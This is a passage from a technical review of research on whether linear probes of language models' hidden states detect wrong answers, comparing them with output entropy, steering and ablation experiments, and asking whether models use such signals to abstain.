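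The probe may also have learned a shortcut of treating negation as a sign of error, since most of the training answers were affirmative statements. In one of its most confident mistakes, Llama's probe gave a score of 0.000 to the correct answer that the drug bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a symptom in a patient with schizophrenia. Several other correct answers containing "not" also got very low scores.

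### Output uncertainty under the same changes

Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy computed from samples did better than either kind of probe on new datasets. In the medical study, moving from textbook style to the other three writing styles lowered AUROC by an average of 0.095 for the probe and 0.063 for P(True), an output-based score. On clinical notes, P(True) had the higher AUROC for all four models. P(True) also needs no labels, and for the two larger models it did about as well as the probe overall. For those two models, the probe's main advantage is therefore that it works before the model has replied.

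Token entropy did badly in this study, averaging 0.58 on textbook style and about 0.50 on the others. This is weak evidence about output uncertainty in general, because the model was judging supplied answers. Entropy therefore measured the model's doubt about its verdict, which can be equally low for right and wrong answers. For example, entropy is low both when the model is sure "Canberra" is right and replies "Yes" and when it is sure "Sydney" is wrong and replies "No".

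Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, make a more direct comparison, first testing which inputs to a probe remain useful when the data changes. Their seven datasets contain short-answer, yes-no and multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they computed 19 kinds of input from the model's internal numbers and output probabilities, and they trained a separate linear probe on each kind. The table shows six of these kinds. The AUROCs in the first column are averages over five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and those in the other two columns are for Qwen3 8B alone.

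| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state of last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Token entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

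The lookback ratio measures how much the model draws on the question, relative to its own earlier answer tokens, when it generates each new token. Internal variance consists of just three numbers. Two of them describe how much the hidden states differ between layers. One of these, circular variance, is

$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar{h}_l}{\lVert \bar{h}_l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

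where $\bar{h}_l$ is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. It is 0 if the hidden states at all layers point the same way. With only two layers at right angles, it would be 0.29. The third number is token entropy.

Inputs with thousands of numbers did best on familiar data but lost most of their advantage when the format changed. A probe with three inputs is far less able to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. More complex probes also tended to transfer worse than linear ones. The inputs ranked quite differently for Gemma 3 12B, so the success of internal variance may not extend to other models.

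Raw entropy may still transfer despite the low figures for token entropy, which come from a linear probe with one input. Such a probe can learn little except whether high values mean right or wrong answers. If the link between entropy and correctness is weak in the training data, the probe may learn the wrong sign and rank new answers in reverse, which would explain AUROCs below 0.5. Raw entropy has no sign to learn, because low entropy always counts as evidence of correctness.

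The second experiment by Srey and colleagues does include raw entropy. Three models wrote texts of up to 512 tokens about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split the texts into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4 Mini marked each claim true or false. The researchers trained some probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies and others on about 7,000 short answers from the seven datasets above. They tested all the probes on that set of biographies and on eight other sets. The table compares the probes with raw token entropy and with semantic entropy from five samples.

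| Score | Qwen3 8B, biographies | Qwen3 8B, other sets | Gemma 3 12B, biographies | Gemma 3 12B, other sets | Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | Llama 3.1 8B, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, trained on biographies | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.741 | 0.594 | 0.661 | 0.562 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on short answers | 0.549 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Internal-variance probe, trained on short answers | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.591 | 0.775 | 0.660 |
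| Token entropy | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.606 | 0.756 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.668 | 0.726 | 0.626 | 0.692 | 0.634 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the hidden-state probe trained on biographies performed better on biographies than any other method in the table. On the other datasets, both kinds of entropy did better than this probe for all three models. Output uncertainty was therefore more reliable than an ordinary correctness probe when the subject changed.

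But the AUROC of entropy also fell for Gemma and Llama, by 0.085 and 0.094, although entropy was not trained on biographies. Errors may simply be harder to detect on the other sets. The marking may also be less accurate on those sets, because GPT-5.4 Mini had reference texts only for the first set of biographies. Random marking errors would move every AUROC towards 0.5.

The internal-variance probe did about as well as entropy on the other sets, with differences of 0.001 to 0.015. But entropy is one of the probe's three inputs and may provide most of its predictive power, so this result may not be separate evidence for internal signals. Training a version without entropy on the same short answers would show how much the hidden states contribute.

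Srey and colleagues fed the claims written by Qwen3 8B into a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, and applied a combination of three probes built on the smaller model. This combination had an average AUROC of 0.694 on the eight other sets, compared with 0.673 for the same combination built on Qwen3 8B itself. If the probes relied on information about Qwen3 8B's reliability that only its own internal numbers contain, they should have done worse on another model's. The signal that carries over to new subjects could instead be how plausible or familiar the claim is to language models in general. Substituting a second model doesn't work with every pair, and with Gemma 3 12B as the second model the average AUROC was 0.623.

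### When reasoning comes before the answer

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the token entropy at its final answer can be low even if repeated attempts produce different answers. Suppose a model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. In 60% of attempts it correctly concludes that the energy is 36 joules. In the other 40% it doesn't square the speed and concludes that the energy is 6 joules. After either conclusion, it repeats that number as its final answer with a probability of 0.99. The token entropy at the final answer is only 0.06 nats, whether the answer is right or wrong, but the entropy over final answers from many attempts is 0.67 nats.

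In general, for an answer $A$ and a written chain of reasoning $R$:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A; R)$$

$H(A \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after the reasoning is written, and $I(A; R)$ is the uncertainty about which answer the reasoning will lead to. Token entropy at the final answer measures only the first term. Measuring the sum of the two requires sampling whole chains of reasoning, which can take thousands of tokens per attempt. Averaging token entropy over the entire text takes less compute, but it mixes uncertainty about the result with uncertainty about wording.

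Srey and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning made models more confident in their multiple-choice answers even when those answers were wrong. They found a related effect with Gemma 3 12B on yes-no questions when they computed the probes' inputs from the answer tokens alone instead of the whole response. Some inputs based on hidden states improved, but several based on output probabilities became much worse. One would expect this if the model had already settled on its answer, because the probabilities would then vary little and give a probe little to use.

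They also compared three prompts, which asked for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. Probes generally did worst with the one-sentence prompt, and step-by-step reasoning restored part of the loss. Yet the reasoning prompts did not make answers to the multiple-choice questions less accurate. A short explanation may add standard phrases but little information about whether the answer is right. On a set of harder maths problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance. Removing sentences that did not contribute to the reasoning had mixed effects, so extra text can explain only part of the loss. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning mode, so these results don't show how probes behave in models trained to reason at length.

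The probe's position matters more in a long solution than in a short answer. At the end of the question, the model hasn't started its solution, so a probe can predict success only from what the hidden states encode about the problem's difficulty. This may be why the trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed on GSM8K. Halfway through a solution, the hidden states can also reflect the steps written so far, including any mistakes.

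Labeling every step by whether the final answer is correct is a crude way to train a probe on intermediate steps. Correct steps are labeled "wrong" if the model makes a mistake in the last line, and a mistake is labeled "right" if the model later corrects it. A probe trained on these labels estimates the chance that the model will eventually succeed, which is useful for deciding whether to let the model continue. Training a probe to find the step where the reasoning went wrong would require labeling each step on its own correctness.

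Training probes on long texts may help them work on shorter ones. In the medical study, Mishra and colleagues cite a finding by Obeso and colleagues that probes trained on long texts also worked on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did not work on long texts. The near-chance results in the table above for hidden-state probes trained on short answers fit this pattern.

### Code

Two of the 16 datasets used by Cohen and colleagues consist of programming tasks. At the best layer, probes trained on these tasks predicted correctness with accuracies of 0.55 to 0.80 on one set and 0.63 to 0.77 on the other, depending on the model, where chance is about 0.5. It is less clear what "correct" means, because the paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference but describes the probe as predicting whether the model's next token is right. A program can differ from the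 reference in every line and still work, and a correct first token is almost no evidence that the program will run. These results are therefore weak evidence that probes can detect faulty code.

Output uncertainty is also harder to measure for code. Token entropy rises when a model could give a variable several names, even though the name doesn't affect what the program does. Semantic entropy would have to group programs by behaviour, for example by running each sample on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Ten samples that share a bug would still have a semantic entropy of zero, like the ten answers of "Sydney" to question B.

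Researchers can also easily label programs for a probe by running tests, though a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A fair comparison would label one set of programs with thorough tests, score each program both with a probe and by how much the model's samples differ in behaviour, and then repeat the process in a programming language the probe was not trained on.

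## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and measure what happens to its answers.

### Four ways to intervene

Restoring hidden states, also called causal tracing, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model answers a question such as "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and the software saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the software blanks out the book's title. The third run repeats the corrupted run but restores one saved hidden state. If "Charles", the first word of the answer, becomes probable again, that hidden state carried enough information to recover the answer. The method can miss information that travels along several paths at once, because restoring only one of them may change little.

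Ablating a component means removing it, usually by replacing its output with zeros. The component is often a layer's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, or its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If accuracy falls, the model depended on the component, but perhaps only to produce coherent text.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. If behaviour changes as expected, and changes much less with a random vector of the same size, the vector's direction can influence that behaviour. It may not do so in normal use, since adding a large vector can create hidden states that would never otherwise occur.

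Erasing a direction $w$ of length 1 removes the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Erasing the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ from $h = (5, 0)$ gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has a score of 0 along $w$. If a behaviour disappears after erasure, it depended on that direction. Checking only whether a probe still works does not show whether the model's answers depended on it.

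### Whether the probe and the answer depend on the same parts

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether the parts of a model that produce its answers also produce the information about how reliable those answers are, or whether separate parts estimate reliability. They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Three of their five datasets (TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CounterFact) contain open questions about facts, and the other two (MMLU and ARC) are multiple-choice exams.

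They sampled 32 answers to each training question and trained a P(IK) probe to predict the share that were right. The probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state of the question's last token. They left the language model unchanged when training the probe, whereas the original P(IK) experiment changed it.

For the restoration test, they applied the TriviaQA probe to 100 CounterFact questions. They restored hidden states one location at a time and recorded the probability $m$ of the right answer's first token and the probe's output $p$. If both depend on the same locations, each restoration should bring them back by the same proportion:

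$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after a restoration. If $m$ was 0.9 and 0.1 in the first two runs, it should also return halfway, to 0.5. This prediction had an $R^2$ above 0.6 in most cases. In 403 of 414 combinations of model and question, it fit better than at least 95% of the chance fits obtained by shuffling the locations.

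The probe's output and the probability of the right answer can move in opposite directions, at least at some locations. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have a mechanism that discourages it from copying words out of the question.

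In the removal test, the researchers took out one attention or feed-forward block at a time and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's average output changed. They left out CounterFact and split ARC into questions from one exam, Mercury, and questions from 20 others.

| Dataset | Models | Lowest $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ | Highest $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
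| WebQuestions | 8 | −0.81 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| MMLU | 7 | −0.50 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| ARC, Mercury | 7 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| ARC, other exams | 8 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The paper gives an overall median of 0.33, although the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.52. Six values are negative, meaning the prediction did worse than always guessing the average accuracy. The fit was still better than chance in 36 of the 38 cases by the same shuffling test, but a prediction can beat random shuffles and be quite inaccurate.

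Removing a single block often has little effect on a large model, so the researchers also removed random sets of blocks, giving each block a 20% chance of removal. They used regression to estimate how much each block contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were related in almost every case, but the $R^2$ ranged from only 0.06 to 0.53. Noise in the estimates probably lowered these values.

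### The objection to a last-layer probe

The probe reads the same hidden state that the model uses to compute the first token of its answer. Anything that garbles this hidden state will tend to change both the answer and the probe's output, whatever the probe measures. For example, many of the same removals would probably change the output of a probe trained to detect whether a question is about a person.

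Two details of the removal test strengthen this objection. First, the prediction uses the absolute change in the probe's output, because severe damage sometimes raised that output without improving the answers. The test therefore treats a rise in the estimated chance of success as agreeing with a fall in the actual success rate. Second, one of the best fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.84, came from the probe for Llama 2 13B on the Mercury questions, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, where guessing gives 0.5. A good fit in this test evidently doesn't require a good probe, although balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so this probe might still have ranked the questions to some extent.

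There is also some evidence against the objection. In 27 of the 38 cases, the probe's average output after a removal predicted the model's new accuracy better than chance, without any adjustment. A probe that merely reacted to damage would be less likely to do this, although one whose output always drops on garbled input could do it too. Repeating the tests with a last-layer probe for an unrelated property would show how much of the agreement is specific to reliability.

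The restoration test leaves out questions where the right answer had a probability of 0.05 or less in the clean run, because restoring hidden states can't bring back an answer that was never likely. This excludes confident errors, such as one about Terence Blanchard's instrument. In some of these cases, the probe's output seemed to depend on the locations that produced the model's wrong answer. This would be consistent with a probe that responds to the model's confidence in whatever answer it is about to give.

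The SCIURus experiments are good evidence that the probe's signal arises along with the answer and not in a clearly separate part of the network. They do not show that the model uses the signal, because none of the interventions changed the signal alone.

### Steering and erasing a correctness direction

In *The Confidence Manifold*, researchers scaled a correctness probe's weights to length 1 and added multiples of this vector to the hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen2 7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering. It fell to 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and rose to 61% with the strongest push the other way, a difference of 9.1 points between the two. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3. Across six instruction-tuned models, steering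 along the probe's direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points.

The direction therefore affects the answers, but not by much. Pushing the model towards "correct" at full strength still left more than half of the answers wrong. The push might work simply by making the model less likely to repeat popular beliefs, which would lower the error rate on TruthfulQA even if the model had no estimate of its own reliability.

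The researchers then used an algorithm that looks for the direction whose removal most reduces a linear classifier's ability to separate right and wrong answers. After they removed it, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection, but this nearly follows from the algorithm's design. The experiment tests how removing the direction affects a classifier's ability to detect errors, not whether it changes the model's answers.

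Another experiment, distributed alignment search, estimates how many dimensions carry the signal. It finds a small set of directions in the hidden state and swaps the values along them between a right and a wrong answer. If these directions carry the signal, the swap should reverse which answer is predicted to be correct. The researchers tried sets of 1 to 32 directions in five models and got the best results with 1 to 5.

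This supports a signal with few dimensions, but the limit of five is loose. A set of 32 directions can include any set of 5, so adding directions can't lower the best possible score. The lower scores with 32 directions must come from the difficulty of fitting that many directions with limited data. The differences were also small. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the score was 0.944 with 3 directions and 0.935 with 32.

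The researchers stress that only this last experiment provides evidence about how many dimensions the model uses. Steering tests one direction, and for a two-way distinction such as right and wrong, erasing one direction can be enough even if the model uses several. They tested each model at one layer, on questions from the dataset used to find the directions, and they say they do not know what the individual dimensions represent.

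### Why a good probe can be poor at steering

A probe's direction may be the wrong one to push a hidden state along. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and true and false statements differ by 1 on average in both. Among statements of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, a probe that uses the differences between the averages, (1, 1), as its weights has an AUROC of 0.67. The best linear probe divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives weights of (0.11, 1) and an AUROC of 0.77. It largely ignores the first number because that number is noisy. But if the model uses both numbers, a push along this probe's direction barely changes the first.

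*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this with a series of directions that run from a noise-adjusted probe to the plain difference of averages:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states for the two kinds of text, and $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden states vary within each kind. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves only the difference of averages. Pushing the hidden states further along a direction changes the model's behaviour more, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

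The researchers used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, positive and negative reviews, and three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But when used for steering on TruthfulQA, the best probe's direction moved the balance between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of averages did. The best steering direction lay closer to the difference of averages than the best probe in all six main comparisons, and in 59 of 60 when they also varied the layer.

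The size of the gap is less certain. In the main experiment on reviews, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, but much of this seems to have come from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, a direction with a strong noise adjustment ($\lambda$ equal to the average variance of the hidden state's numbers) had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of averages. The 22% is for Llama and does not describe its best probe, which used a much weaker adjustment with matched texts. On TruthfulQA with matched texts, the probe's direction had 1.3 times the effect of the difference of averages in Gemma, because the latter's effect had fallen by about two thirds.

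*The Confidence Manifold* changed the error rate by 9.1 points by steering with a probe's weights. These results suggest that another direction might have changed it more. A weak effect from steering with a probe's weights is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the information, and a strong effect from steering with the difference of averages doesn't show that the model uses exactly what the probe detects.

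The same researchers also transferred directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe, while the transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own directions. So the models may share more of what a probe can detect than of what changes their behaviour. Part of the loss could come from the map, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral ones.

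A probe's output also depends on how researchers train it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard maths problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model continue from many points in each solution to see where it could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, a single step made success practically impossible, while in others the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

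For the 8B model, a probe trained on whether the final answer was right gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the solutions with a fatal step, but to only 47% of those that were always recoverable. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained on how often continuations succeeded, tended to rank the recoverable solutions higher. The probes also differed in other details of their training. Because their rankings disagree, a probe's ranking alone can't show which estimate of reliability, if any, the model uses.

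### Neurons that set output uncertainty

Some components affect confidence directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer. A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward block that scales a fixed vector added to the hidden state.

Entropy neurons have large vectors that barely affect any logit directly. They act through normalisation, which divides the hidden state by the standard deviation of its numbers just before the model computes the logits. An entropy neuron makes the hidden state larger, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits shrink together.

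If a neuron doubles the standard deviation in the four-word example from the first section, it halves the logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to 2. The top word's probability falls from 0.44 to 0.35 and the entropy rises from 1.21 to 1.34 nats, but the words stay in the same order.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average values, with and without letting the normalisation change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the normalisation fixed made no significant difference to the effect. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models up to the size of Llama 2 7B. They also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies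 in text. These frequencies are a sensible default when the model has little other information.

Entropy neurons can change a model's token entropy while rarely changing its most probable token. The correctness of a greedy answer would then stay the same while its output uncertainty changed, so at least part of output uncertainty comes from a process that does not choose the answer. A linear probe can't compute entropy from the logits, but it could detect how far the hidden state extends along these neurons' fixed directions, which could help it predict entropy.

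It is less clear whether these neurons respond to the model's reliability. When text repeated itself, they raised the entropy of the model's predictions, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. Neurons that lower confidence helped when the model's prediction was wrong and hurt when it was right. But the tests used next-token prediction on ordinary text, so they don't show that the neurons become more active when the model lacks the answer to a question. *The Confidence Manifold* notes that the number of dimensions it found, 2 to 8, is close to the number of known confidence mechanisms, but treats this as a coincidence.

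### Familiar names and refusals

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals that influence whether a model refuses a question when it lacks the answer. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the hidden state's individual numbers.

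They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that, across all four types of item, were active on one group but not the other. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

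The features came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown items, adding the "unknown" feature made the 2B model refuse almost every time, and it could make the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced them slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a mechanism already in the base model. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the item's name, and the model needs that attention to retrieve facts about the item.

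The result from removing the direction is more convincing than the result from adding it, because the added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state. Adding vectors that large could cause effects that never occur naturally, although the researchers compared the results with those from adding vectors along ten random features. Removal changes only the part of the hidden state that already lies along the direction.

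These features are the clearest case of a model using something that a probe could detect. But they are active on a name before the model has produced an answer, so they track familiarity rather than correctness. A. A. Milne is presumably familiar to Mistral 7B, which still gave the wrong birth year for him. If familiarity suppresses refusal, it could contribute to confident errors like this one.

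### Which errors turn into "I don't know"

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* includes a steering test on the PopQA questions described earlier, where the model can abstain and its wrong answers are either uncertain or confident. The researchers steered towards "unknown", using the average hidden state for questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts, minus the average for the other questions. The table shows the increase in abstentions in percentage points.

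| Type of answer before steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answer | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The direction works much better than a random one on uncertain errors, but leaves nearly all confident errors in place. If the model had a strong internal signal that its confident errors were wrong, this push might be expected to turn them into abstentions. A simpler explanation for the difference is that uncertain answers have close competitors. If an answer's logit is 0.5 above that of "I don't know", a push that narrows the gap by 1 makes the model abstain, but the same push doesn't change the answer if the gap is 5. Consistent with this explanation, stronger random pushes also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

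The direction may not represent missing knowledge as such. The model already abstained on most of the questions used to define "unknown", so the direction mostly separates abstentions from right answers. The researchers didn't test a direction based only on wrong answers. Steering also rarely corrected errors when the model could have given the right answer. In Llama it corrected 11% of these errors, compared with 6% for a random direction, and in the other two models it did no better than chance.

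For this concept, steering with the probe's direction worked about as well as steering with the difference of averages in Qwen and Gemma, but worse in Llama. The probe also helped choose which questions to steer. When the researchers steered only the questions it flagged, rather than all of them, abstentions on uncertain errors rose by 29 points instead of 25 in Llama, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma, for the same loss of right answers. Neither the probe nor first-token entropy was consistently better for choosing the questions. By the researchers' criteria, entropy worked better in Llama but not in the other two models.

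### Whether confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models use confidence when they decide to abstain. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave that choice. The model then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so this part of the evidence covers larger models too.

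GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's general difficulty or wording did. A 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But confidence alone explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect).

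Steering requires access to hidden states, so the researchers ran this test on Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. For 25 of them, the probability of the best option was far above that of abstaining, and for the other 25 the gap was small. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, and the researchers added it at 1.5% to 6% of the hidden state's size. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

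This is a very large effect for a small push, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. The vector was defined partly by the probability of abstaining, so it should be expected to change how often the model abstains. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real options. But the model always picked the most probable option, so the starting probabilities and the shift together determine whether it abstains. A vector taken from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would be a better test of whether confidence in an answer controls abstention.

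The measurements from the first round avoid this problem. Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in its answer in words. These ratings were worse than output probability at separating right from wrong answers, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for output probability. Linear probes on Gemma's hidden state just before its answer predicted both measures, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 for output probability and 0.39 for the ratings.

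A probe at the same position predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for output probability. After the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. They conclude that abstention depends on confidence and not on special access to whether the answer is right. The data for Gemma on these questions fit that conclusion, but the probe had found little extra information that the model could have used. The same test would be more informative on questions where a probe clearly outperforms output uncertainty.

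## What each measure shows about a model's knowledge of its own reliability

Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that a model knows how reliable its answers are. The argument has three premises:

1. A probe can read from the hidden state whether the model's answer is right.
2. What it reads concerns this model's reliability, not just the difficulty of the question.
3. The model can use that information in what it says or does.

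"Know" here means only that the model contains the information and can use it, and implies nothing about consciousness. If the second or third premise fails, the probe can still be a good error detector, but the person using it has the knowledge, not the model, just as a blood test can reveal an illness that the patient hasn't noticed.

### Which errors a probe can read

High AUROCs on new questions support the first premise for errors in general, but the support is much weaker for some kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training text. For an obscure person, it has no such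 association and may produce any plausible city.

Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual prompts. To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives AUROCs for how well different scores separated each kind of error from right answers.

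| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The sorting rule probably exaggerates the contrast. Blocking attention can change a confident prediction more than a less confident one, so the rule tends to put confident errors in the associated group. The threshold also means that associated errors depend on the subject's name more than many right answers do, which may be why answer probability does slightly worse than chance on them. But the probes were trained on 1,000 associated errors and still separated them poorly from right answers. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' weak results on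 errors a model repeats.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most page views, these errors made up 14% of Llama's answers and 29% of its errors. For those with the fewest, they made up about 1% of both. A probe can therefore score well on a dataset full of obscure names and still miss many of the errors users see when they ask about famous people.

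### Whether the information is specific to the model

A probe can predict errors by detecting hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways this happens. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can do well by recognising the subject. If a dataset mixes yes-no questions with open ones, the probe can learn that the model answers yes-no questions correctly more often. A probe can also learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, one dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it would count "mathematics" as an error.

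Seo and colleagues define self-awareness as the part of the prediction that comes from information about the model, and estimate it by subtraction:

$$A(\text{model}) \approx A(\text{question and model}) - A(\text{question})$$

Here $A$ measures how well a predictor detects errors. The paper concludes that existing methods rely heavily on information about the question. The subtraction may be too strict, because it attributes any overlap between information about the question and information about the model's knowledge to the question. For example, an obscure name is part of the question, but it also tends to coincide with missing knowledge in the model. If both kinds of information predict the same errors, the difference can be zero even though the hidden state contains both.

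Moore and colleagues provide some evidence that hidden states represent a kind of difficulty that people share. They trained linear regressions on hidden states to predict how much people disagreed on 421 general-knowledge questions and how long they took to answer. Human uncertainty was easier to detect in the hidden states than in the models' output probabilities. A correctness probe could also draw on this general difficulty.

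A more direct test is to train the probe on another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own hidden state at the end of the question, and others used that of a different model given the same question. On full test sets, the target's own states gave no reliable advantage.

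Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of probing a model's own hidden states. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Suppose models A and B agree in this way on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe on B's hidden states predicts B's successes perfectly. The probe will also be right about A on those 80 questions, without access to A. The researchers therefore still trained the probes on all questions, but added a test limited to questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

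The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers.

| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
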